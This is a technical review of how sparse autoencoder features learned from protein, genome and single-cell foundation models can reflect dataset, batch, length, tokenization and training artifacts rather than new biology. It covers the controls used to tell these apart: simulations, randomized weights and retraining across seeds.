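# Technical and dataset artifacts among the learned features of biological foundation models

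## Features, annotations and artifacts

A biological foundation model is a large neural network trained without task labels on biological data such as protein sequences, DNA or the gene-expression profiles of single cells. Biologists use these models to predict protein structure, estimate the effects of mutations and classify cells. It is harder to establish what the models have learned, because they represent information as long vectors of unlabeled numbers. Since 2024 several groups have used a small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break these vectors down into thousands of features. Some features match known biology, such as binding sites or the cell cycle. Many match nothing in the databases, and these have attracted interest as possible leads to undiscovered biology. They may also reflect how people collected, selected or formatted the data for the model.

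### What the models read and predict

Protein models read amino-acid sequences. ESM-2, the protein model used in most SAE work, treats each amino acid as one token, the smallest unit a model reads. According to *Bingo*, a later workflow built on ESM-2, the developers trained the model by hiding 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and having it predict them from the rest. To do this well, the model has to learn something about which residues (amino acids in a chain) tend to occur together. ESM-2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. At every layer, it computes a vector for each residue, called an activation, which has 320 numbers in the smallest version.

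Genome models differ in how they split DNA into tokens. Nucleotide Transformer uses non-overlapping six-letter tokens, so in *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* a sequence of 10,026 letters became 1,671 tokens. Its developers trained it to fill in masked tokens, using the genomes of 850 species according to the review *Foundation models in molecular biology*. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, reads single nucleotides, up to a million at a time, and predicts each one from those before it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion base pairs.

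Single-cell models take as input a count of RNA molecules for each gene in a cell, rather than a sequence, so their developers must choose how to turn the counts into tokens. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, describe the method used for Geneformer. They divide each gene's expression by that gene's median non-zero value across the training corpus, sort the genes from highest to lowest, and give the model the ordered list of gene names. They then mask 15% of the genes and train the model to predict them. They trained the current version on about 104 million human cells. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* notes that the ranking discards absolute abundance. The same review describes the alternative in scGPT, which pairs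 each gene's token with a binned expression value and predicts masked values.

### From activations to features

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning on their own. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024 preprint, later published in *Nature Methods*) compared each number with known protein annotations and found at most 46 per layer of the smallest ESM-2 that tracked an annotation well. The usual explanation is superposition. A model that has to represent more properties than it has dimensions can give each property its own direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few properties are present in any one input. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

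Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained one SAE for each of the 18 layers of Geneformer's largest version. (The paper lists Geneformer's training task as next-token prediction, which the developers' own account contradicts; the SAE method does not depend on it.) Let $x$ be an activation, here the 1,152 numbers that a layer computes for one gene in one cell, and let $\mu$ be the average activation over the SAE's training set. The encoder multiplies the centred activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset:

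$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - \mu) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

The vector $h$ has 4,608 entries, one per feature and four for every dimension of $x$. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest entries, with $k = 32$ here, and sets all the others to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(h, k)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + \mu = \mu + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

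where $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, has length one. Training adjusts the matrices to make the reconstruction loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Feature $j$ is the direction $d_j$ together with the inputs on which $z_j$ is not zero. For any gene in any cell, 32 of the 4,608 features are active, fewer than 1%. The sums of the active directions, each weighted by its $z_j$, recovered 77% to 85% of the variance in Geneformer's activations, depending on the layer.

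Other groups enforce sparsity differently. Simon and Zou expanded ESM-2's 320 dimensions to 10,240 features and, instead of using a TopK step, added an L1 penalty to the loss. This penalty on the total size of the feature values pushes most of them to zero. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire used BatchTopK, which keeps the $kB$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some nucleotides end up with more active features than others.

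None of these losses includes a biological term. Training favours a direction if it helps to reconstruct the activations, so a direction can represent any property that the model's activations vary with, whether that is a binding site, the length of a sequence or the laboratory a cell came from.

### Matching features to annotations

This process gives each feature an index number but no meaning. To interpret a feature, researchers compare its activity with annotations, which are labels from curated sources. They mostly use one of two methods, depending on whether the labels apply to positions in a sequence or to genes.

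For proteins, Simon and Zou took labels from Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. They sampled 50,000 proteins and tested 433 concepts, including domains, binding sites and motifs. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, they counted it as active wherever it exceeded a threshold, trying five thresholds and keeping the best one for each pair of feature and concept. They scored the agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

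$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's active residues that carry the label. Simon and Zou defined recall as the share of labelled *domains* in which the feature is active at least once, rather than the usual share of labelled residues on which it is active. The usual recall is low for a feature that marks only a few positions in a long domain. One such feature is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. Its precision on the test proteins was perfect, and its recall was 0.011 counted by residue and 1.0 counted by domain. Simon and Zou counted a feature and a concept as matched if their F1 exceeded 0.5 in one half of the proteins and again in the held-out half.

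Suppose a feature is active on ten residues in a set of proteins, and the database labels five kinase domains in that set, each 250 residues long. Four of the active residues fall within three of the labelled domains. Another three fall within a sixth kinase domain that no curator has labelled yet.

| How the feature is scored | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labels, recall by domain | 4/10 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.48 |
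| Existing labels, recall by residue | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/1,250 = 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Sixth domain labelled, recall by domain | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.68 |

The feature falls short of the 0.5 cut-off under the existing labels but meets it once someone adds the missing label. Goodfire later used the same domain-based score to match Evo 2's features with genome annotations.

Single-cell features call for a different procedure, because the usual databases group genes into sets and do not label positions. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active on average and looked for gene sets that were over-represented among them. The sets came from five databases: Gene Ontology (biological processes), KEGG and Reactome (pathways), STRING (protein interactions) and TRRUST (transcription factors and their targets). The test is Fisher's exact test. If a set contains $K$ of the $N$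 genes under consideration, and $x$ of the feature's 20 genes belong to it, the test computes the probability of an overlap at least that large when someone draws 20 genes at random:

$$p = \sum_{i \ge x} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}}$$

If a pathway contains 200 of 20,000 genes, 20 genes chosen at random would include 0.2 pathway genes on average. The probability of finding five by chance is roughly one in a million.

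Testing thousands of features against thousands of gene sets requires millions of tests, and many would give small p-values by chance. Kendiukhov therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $i$ at which the p-value is no greater than $0.05 \cdot i/m$, and accepts all matches up to that rank. This aims to limit the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones to 5%. A feature counts as annotated if at least one of its gene set matches is accepted.

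An F1 above 0.5 requires the label to account for a fair part of the feature's activity, whereas Fisher's test requires only that the overlap be larger than expected by chance. In the pathway example, the feature may still count as matched even though 15 of the 20 genes lie outside the pathway.

### What "unmatched" means

An unmatched feature is one that passes no chosen test of agreement with any annotation in the databases consulted. Whether a feature counts as unmatched therefore depends on the database, the test and the threshold. The invented kinase feature, for example, would have matched at a cut-off of 0.4. In Kendiukhov's atlas of scGPT, 32.4% of the features at layer 7 matched a gene set in the five databases, but 99.0% were significantly enriched in at least one cell type. Whether most of that layer is "unannotated" depends on which comparison is used. For the same reason, it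 would be a mistake to read much into the fact that Simon and Zou could label under a fifth of ESM-2's features, while Kendiukhov could label about half of Geneformer's.

A feature can fail to match an annotation for several reasons, the simplest being that the annotation is missing. Simon and Zou describe a feature that is active on one conserved residue of the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. The feature was strongly active in one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro, a separate database, confirmed that the protein has the motif. The feature still matched because curators had labelled the rest of the family. If they had labelled only a few members, it could have gone unmatched. In a public review of *InterPLM*, a reviewer asked whether missing labels would already have been available from BLAST, the standard search for similar sequences, or TrEMBL,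 UniProt's automatically annotated section. Where they would, a feature is unmatched only because Swiss-Prot is smaller and stricter.

The chosen database also omits some kinds of well-known biology. Another of Simon and Zou's features detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural pattern that occurs in proteins with quite different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation. More broadly, labels on individual positions would miss evolutionary relatedness, because an organism's place in the tree of life is a property of its whole genome. Goodfire has studied how Evo 2 represents that tree.

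A feature may also go unmatched because it mixes several known motifs. If it divides its activity equally among four unrelated motifs in the database, its precision against each is 0.25, so even with perfect recall its F1 is only 0.4.

The remaining possibilities are that the feature is an artifact or that it reflects new biology. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that when a protein model's feature helps predict some property but has no known functional association, it plays a role in an unknown mechanism. This seems a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but the lack of a known association is equally compatible with all the other explanations, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer new biology.

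### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a feature whose activity is explained by how people collected, sampled, formatted or modelled the data, rather than by the biology it is taken to represent.

One source of artifacts is the input format. Tokens have positions, sequences have lengths, and tokenization imposes boundaries that do not exist in the cell. Some formats also truncate the input. Geneformer accepts at most 4,096 genes per cell, which Chen and colleagues report is enough to fit 93% of the cells in their corpus in full. The other cells lose their lowest-ranked genes, and a feature could respond to that truncation.

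Another is the composition of the training data. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, list skewed sequence composition and the uneven sampling of species and geographic regions among the biases of public sequence collections. Repeated stretches and contaminated records belong here as well. It is easy to forget that the SAE has training data of its own, which may differ from the model's. Chen and colleagues excluded immortalized cell lines when they trained Geneformer, yet Kendiukhov fitted the main set of Geneformer SAEs to K562 cells, an immortalized leukaemia line. Those features describe how the model handles a sort of cell that its developers had deliberately kept from it. (Kendiukhov also trained SAEs on a mixture of K562 and normal tissue, as a control.)

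The last is measurement. The donor, batch, sequencing depth and instrument all affect the data. Chen and colleagues found, for instance, that Geneformer's representations of cells shifted between single-cell and single-nucleus sequencing.

A feature can be an artifact even if the model has made no error. A feature that tracks sequence length may do so very accurately, and length is a real property of the input. Any mistake lies in the interpretation. For example, a feature that is active throughout the proteins of one bacterial genus accurately indicates their origin, but it becomes an artifact when somebody presents it as a structural motif.

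A feature that matches an annotation can still be an artifact. Many secreted proteins begin with a signal peptide, a short segment that directs them out of the cell. A feature that is active on the first few positions of every protein, whatever the sequence, will be active in every signal peptide. Its recall by domain is therefore perfect, and its precision is roughly the share of proteins that have a signal peptide. If that share is above one third, F1 exceeds 0.5 and the feature goes into the atlas as a signal-peptide detector. Position is a confound here, a variable related to both the feature and the label. The same problem can occur with gene sets. Breaking up a tissue to obtain single cells can switch on stress genes, so a feature that marks rough handling may well match "stress response" in Gene Ontology.

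A published match between a feature and an annotation can also be less general than its label suggests. The Evo 2 paper reported a feature, f/19746, associated with prophages (viral genomes lodged in bacterial DNA). *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested the feature on every genome in its test set. In some genomes its activity cleanly matched the prophage regions, but in others it had a noisy baseline or scattered activity outside them. Averaged over genomes, and after a clustering step, its predictions still reached a Matthews correlation of 0.636 with the true regions (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The feature therefore carries information about prophages, but its behaviour in the noisy genomes suggests that it responds to something that accompanies prophages more reliably in some bacteria than in others.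 The benchmark does not identify what that is.

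## What the method returns without new biology: simulated data, untrained models and repeated training

An SAE returns thousands of features from almost any set of activations, so the number of unmatched features in an atlas is little evidence of new biology without knowing how many would appear in its absence. Researchers have studied this by simulating data with known causes, scrambling the model's weights, and retraining the SAE from a different initialization. Much of this work is on text models, and only some of it carries over to biology.

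### Why the loss favours nuisance signals

The reconstruction loss averages squared errors over all the inputs, so a feature lowers the loss by roughly the variance it accounts for. A signal of size $s$ that is present in a fraction $p$ of the cells has variance $p(1-p)s^2$, which is largest when half of the cells have the signal.

Suppose a laboratory processes its cells in two equal batches, and the activations of the two batches differ by 3 units along one direction. The variance along that direction is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 9 = 2.25$. A biological program shifts activations by 2 units along another direction but is active in only 2% of the cells, so its variance is $0.02 \times 0.98 \times 4 = 0.078$. Capturing the batch difference removes about 29 times as much error as capturing the program, even though the program's shift in an active cell is two-thirds the size of the batch difference.

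The sparsity rule does not add to this advantage. In a cell where the program is active, leaving it out adds about 4 to the error, whereas leaving out the batch adds 2.25, because each batch lies 1.5 units from the overall mean. A TopK SAE that already has a direction for the program will tend to use it in those cells. An L1 penalty does not favor the batch either, since it applies to the batch feature in half or all of the cells and to the program feature in only 2% of them. The program is harder to learn in the first place because the dictionary has a fixed number of directions and only one training cell in fifty provides evidence for this one.

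In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much a direction's frequency affects whether an SAE recovers it. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers, each a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a known set of 3,200. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and the correct sparsity, so a perfect solution was possible. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common directions were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A program active in 2% of cells would rank in the top 12% or so of these directions, so it would be a borderline case for the three weaker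 SAEs.

Three of the four SAEs failed even when Korznikov and colleagues made all directions equally common. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the directions, while the other three found almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200. Kendiukhov's SAEs for Geneformer use TopK and Goodfire's SAE for Evo 2 uses BatchTopK, though randomly drawn directions are a crude stand-in for what a genome model computes. Kendiukhov's SAEs explained a respectable 77% to 85% of the variance, but an SAE can reach a similar figure with directions that bear little relation to those that generated the data.

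### Simulated cells with a known batch effect

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, ran the closest biological equivalent, a simulation of single-cell data that includes a batch effect. It generates each cell in three steps:

$$x' = x + b, \qquad x'' = x' \odot a, \qquad y = \sum_{j=1}^{100} m_j\, x''_j$$

The vector $x$ holds the activity of 100 gene programs, drawn from Poisson distributions with means from 1.1 to 110. The simulation adds the number $b$ to every program, and $b$ depends on which of three batches the cell belongs to. The vector $a$ depends on the cell's type, of which there are 40. It multiplies each program by 0 or 1, so that each cell type has about 30% of the programs switched on. The term $m_j$ records which genes program $j$ acts on, about a tenth of the 20,000, and $y$ holds the resulting counts.

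Schuster trained ordinary autoencoders on 90,000 such cells to stand in for the foundation model. An autoencoder compresses the counts into a narrow layer and reconstructs them from it. She then trained SAEs on the activations of the narrow layer and looked for the feature that correlated best with each hidden variable. For comparison, she applied three older methods to the same activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) find directions of large variance, and independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions that are statistically independent. The table gives the best correlations for a narrow layer of 150 numbers, with the SAE column averaged over four dictionary sizes.

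| Hidden variable | SAE | PCA | SVD | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs after batch and cell type ($x''$) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Programs after batch only ($x'$) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Original programs ($x$) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Batch ($b$) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 | −0.01 |

(The corresponding values for cell type are mostly negative, down to −0.54 for the SAE. That is odd for a maximum over thousands of features, and it makes them hard to interpret.)

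The SAE features tracked the batch much better than they tracked the original programs, probably because the batch shifts all 100 programs together and so affects nearly every gene, whereas a single program affects one gene in ten. PCA and SVD, which find directions of large variance, tracked the batch nearly as well as the SAE. ICA, which normally equalizes the variance of all directions first, missed the batch altogether and tracked the original programs best. This is a single simulation, but the differences in variance would lead us to expect this pattern.

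Some of the loss happened before the SAE was involved, since an SAE cannot recover a program that the model barely represents. When Schuster predicted the hidden variables from the autoencoder's activations by linear regression, she recovered $x''$ best, followed by cell type, batch, $x'$ and $x$. She concludes that SAEs have no advantage over the simpler methods for recovering known variables, and sees their value in finding unknown features and in steering. She also describes the recovery of $x''$ as nearly perfect in the larger dictionaries, although the average was 0.74.

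She reports a more favourable result for the links between programs and genes. For each program, she took the SAE feature whose associated genes best overlapped the program's genes, and on average that feature covered 75% to 95% of the program's genes. This is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the thresholds for associating a gene with a feature were low. They ranged from the 20th to the 70th percentile of similarity. At the 20th percentile, about 80% of all gene-feature pairs count as associated, so a feature would cover around 80% of any program's genes by chance.

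To see how dictionary size and sparsity change the result, Schuster used a much smaller simulation with three hidden variables, five observed ones and no batch. She varied the dictionary from 2 to 1,000 times the size of the activation. Very small dictionaries did badly, especially with TopK. Larger ones matched the variables better but returned the same variable in several features. With TopK, the number of features per variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size, whatever the value of $k$. With an L1 penalty, the growth depended on the penalty's weight, and a heavy penalty left many features permanently inactive. The best compromise was an L1 SAE with a weight of 0.001 and a dictionary 5 to 50 times the size of the activation.

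TopK came out worst here and best in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, probably because Schuster set $k$ to between 5% and 100% of the dictionary, which is hardly sparse; Kendiukhov kept it under 1%. The duplication matters more to anyone counting unmatched features. If one variable can appear as many features, so can one batch effect, and a thousand unmatched features may represent far fewer than a thousand unknown phenomena.

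### Outliers, dead features and preprocessing

Some features in a trained SAE never activate on any input. These "dead features" are common in SAEs trained on biological models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on a range of models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and their complexes. On the protein model ESM3, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

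They traced most of the deaths to activation outliers, dimensions of the activation that are large and nearly constant across all inputs. Let $w_j$ be the encoder's weights for feature $j$ and $\mu$ the average activation. Before training, when the offsets are still zero, the value that decides whether the feature is active splits into two parts:

$$h_j = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. If one dimension always has a value near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension adds about 10 to $h_j$ on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. A feature with the positive weight is then always on, and one with the negative weight is always off, regardless of the protein.

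Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the outliers by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. From this they derive the share of features that are dead before training begins. For features whose $h_j$ is never positive, it is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 if one checks 100,000 inputs. A feature in a TopK SAE must also rank among the top $k$ of $n$ features on at least one input, which raises the share to approximately

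$$P = \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Simon and colleagues put $\gamma$ for AlphaFold3 at about 15. With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, the formulas then give 39% and 98%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, including some from protein and genome models, $\gamma$ had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with the measured rate of the first kind of death and 0.89 with that of the second.

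Training revives some of these features, but only as fast as the SAE's bias converges to the average activation, and when outliers were severe, most were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the average before training (centring) cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost none in ESM3. On ESM3, the centred SAE also recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one with four times as many features.

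Dead features are easy to spot and nobody will mistake them for new biology, but the remaining features can mislead. Those that are always on describe a constant offset in the model, so they are artifacts of its architecture and training. The others are left to represent everything else with a fraction of the intended dictionary, so more of them are likely to mix several concepts and therefore go unmatched. Refitting the SAE on centred activations may make some of these unmatched features disappear. Kendiukhov's encoder already subtracts the average.

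Centring does not remove a batch effect. In the two-batch example, it leaves the batches at +1.5 and −1.5, and the variance is still 2.25. Whitening also rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Simon and colleagues used it for a few layers, mostly in protein and genome models, where features died because the variance was concentrated in a few directions. It would also cancel the batch's 29-fold advantage, since the batch and the program would both have a variance of 1. However, a feature could still capture the batch, and whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise.

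A laboratory that has untreated control cells in every batch could compute the whitening from those cells alone. That would shrink the directions in which the controls differ, including the batch direction, relative to directions in which only treated cells vary. It would also shrink any biological variation among the controls. The laboratory can use the batch labels to check whether a particular dataset behaves this way.

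### Untrained and randomized models

A different control keeps the real sequences but removes what the model has learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the scrambled model's activations and scored them against Swiss-Prot in the usual way. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched biological concepts in the real model and none did in the scrambled one, although hundreds of the scrambled model's features tracked individual amino acids.

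A model with randomized weights still receives the sequence. Each amino acid enters as its own fixed vector, and random weights turn different vectors into different activations, so an SAE can easily find a direction for tryptophan or glycine. Features in a randomized model must reflect the statistics of the input and the model's architecture. In randomized ESM-2, such features evidently encode residue identity. They could also encode a residue's position or the composition of its surroundings, although Simon and Zou do not report testing for either.

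Results from text models are less reassuring. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of those models. One version had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another kept the trained token vectors but randomized the rest, and a third was the model before its first training step. As a further control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it occurred.

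The features were scored by automated interpretation, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description of it, and then tries to use that description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from wrongly highlighted ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and only the control with inconsistent token vectors fell to near chance. This suggests that much of the score depends on each token having a stable vector. In the smallest models, however, the trained version stood out.

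The two studies are compatible because they test features differently. A description such as "active on the word *of*" can get a perfect score, and a randomized model has many features like that. To match a Swiss-Prot domain, a feature has to pick out certain residues because of their context, which takes some learning. Heap and colleagues found a similar difference when they measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In the trained model, features responded to more tokens in later layers, while in the randomized versions they still responded to only one or a few. They stress that average interpretability scores are poor evidence that SAEs have found learned features, but that their result does not show that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models.

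This matters most for unmatched features, which often have only a written description. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 ESM-2 features and then predict how active each would be on new proteins. The median correlation with the true activity was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. However, they compared the Swiss-Prot scores, but not these descriptions, with results from a model with shuffled weights. An accurate description shows that a feature is consistent, but the shuffled model would probably also yield accurate descriptions of consistent features, such as "active on glycine". Repeating the control on larger protein models would also be useful, since the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 is smaller than any of the Pythia models and the gap between trained and random text models narrowed with size.

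Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, they let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed above 0.8. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. A direction at a similarity of 0.8 has turned by 37 degrees, so the third version still leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. None of the work discussed here reports the same comparison for Swiss-Prot or Gene Ontology matches.

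A feature that is present in the trained model but missing from the randomized one depends on training, but it isn't necessarily biological. A model can also learn to recognize an over-sampled genus or a common contaminant, and features for these may also be missing once its weights are shuffled. Changing the input while leaving the model intact, for example by shuffling a sequence, instead tests which properties of the input the feature depends on.

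### Repeating the training

The last source of features without biological meaning is chance in the SAE's training. Training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measured how many features two SAEs share when they see identical data in identical order and differ only in the random seed. Features have no natural order, so the paper matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama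 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one had no partner in the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap between training runs, and longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs. Simon and Zou's L1 dictionaries for ESM-2 may therefore be more consistent between runs than Kendiukhov's TopK dictionaries for Geneformer, but this is a guess based on results from text models.

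A feature found in only one run can look sensible. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, yet its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1 and seemed to respond to fragments of words. A biologist who found a similar feature in a protein model, with a tidy description and no annotation, would have good reason to look further, and the sensible first step would be to retrain the SAE and see whether the feature comes back.

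More training data help, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. Reconstruction came close to the reference after only 5 million activations, but at that point 2% of the features in one of their SAEs had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million, 29% did. They also prove that the two dictionaries must converge as data accumulate, provided that certain conditions hold, including that a single best set of features exists. That may be false for real activations.

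In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded, for each feature of one SAE, the share of the others that contained a similar direction. The average was about 0.75, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's tests, though Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none.

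The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for this difference, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. As a group, though, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, and each SAE divided that region differently, so they were not pure noise. A biological signal could be divided in the same way, so a feature that fails to reappear may still reflect something real that no single direction captures.

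Hardly any of this work has been done in biology. Schuster trained her SAEs for a real bone marrow dataset with three different seeds, and the number of live features barely changed, but this doesn't show whether the features were the same across seeds.

Replication across seeds therefore helps remove accidents of SAE training but does little to remove batch or length features. A new seed changes only the SAE's starting weights. Every run uses the same cells from the same two batches, and capturing the batch always removes 2.25 units of error. If stable features are the frequent ones that matter most for reconstruction, a batch feature should be among the most stable in the dictionary. Schuster's simulation also suggests this, since the best correlation with batch hardly varied across SAEs of four different sizes.

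This remains an inference, because none of these studies followed a batch or length feature from one seed to the next. The link between frequency and stability is also imperfect. Paulo and Belrose found that all their SAEs shared the most frequently active features, but that many unshared features were active quite often too. Some artifacts may well be unstable, particularly rare ones that resemble the word fragments in GPT-2.

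Still, a filter of this kind can raise the proportion of artifacts among unmatched features. In an invented example, 40 of 100 unmatched features are accidents of one run, each with a 5% chance of reappearing in another. Another 40 track rare biological programs and have a 50% chance of reappearing, while the remaining 20 track batch or length and have a 99% chance. If a researcher keeps only the features that reappear in all of three further runs, the accidents disappear, and about 5 biological features and 19 batch and length features remain. Batch and length features now make up about 80% of the collection, up from 20%. To tell the remaining features apart, the researcher has to change the data, for instance by fitting the SAE to cells from another laboratory, or compare the features directly with length, batch and the other suspected causes.

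## Length, position and tokenization: correlating features with properties of the input

Artifacts of length, position and tokenization are the easiest to check for, because a researcher can compute all three properties from the input itself. The basic method is to correlate each feature's activity with the property. A high correlation may indicate an artifact, but only further tests can show whether the feature responds to the property or to biology correlated with it.

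### How length gets into a feature

Many studies turn each sequence into a single vector before they analyse it, usually by averaging the activations of its tokens. Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, define this average as

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of token $i$ and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of tokens that are not padding. Padding consists of filler tokens that bring all the sequences in a batch to the same length. If a researcher forgets to exclude it, a sequence of 100 tokens in a batch padded to 200 gets an average that is half filler, while a sequence of 200 tokens gets none. The share of filler then gives away the length.

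Excluding the padding does not remove length altogether. Many models add a special token at the start of each sequence and another at the end, and these usually count as valid tokens. If the $n$ ordinary tokens have an average activation of $\bar{h}$ and the two special tokens an average of $s$, the pooled vector is

$$e = \bar{h} + \frac{2}{n+2}\,(s - \bar{h})$$

Suppose the special tokens lie 100 units away from the others along some direction. They then shift the average by 1.96 units in a sequence of 100 tokens and by 0.99 units in a sequence of 200. An SAE trained on the pooled vectors could learn this direction as a feature whose value depends only on length.

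Averaging can also make a genuine motif feature depend on length. A feature that has an activation of 5 on only the six tokens of a motif averages 0.06 over 500 tokens and 0.03 over 1,000. Taking the maximum instead avoids this dilution but favours long sequences. A feature that activates by accident on one token in a thousand will do so at least once in 39% of sequences with 500 tokens and 63% of those with 1,000. A third option is to average only over the tokens where the feature is active. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* when they trained a classifier to predict which genes an antibody came from.

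Pooled vectors seem to preserve properties of the whole sequence better than local ones. Datta and colleagues trained simple classifiers on pooled activations from several genome models and compared them with versions of the models fine-tuned on each task. The classifiers reached 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned models' scores for promoters, which tend to differ from other DNA along their whole length, but only 60% to 88% for splice sites, where a few exact letters matter. The gap may arise partly because pooling dilutes local signals, although other pooling methods did not close it. An SAE trained on pooled vectors probably has the same bias, so its features would favour length over short motifs.

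Truncation produces a different pattern in length features. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026) describes a software library that truncates any sequence longer than a genome model's maximum input. The activation of a length feature in such a model would rise with sequence length up to that maximum and then stay flat, because the model receives the same number of tokens from every longer sequence. This plateau would be visible in a scatter plot but not in a single correlation coefficient.

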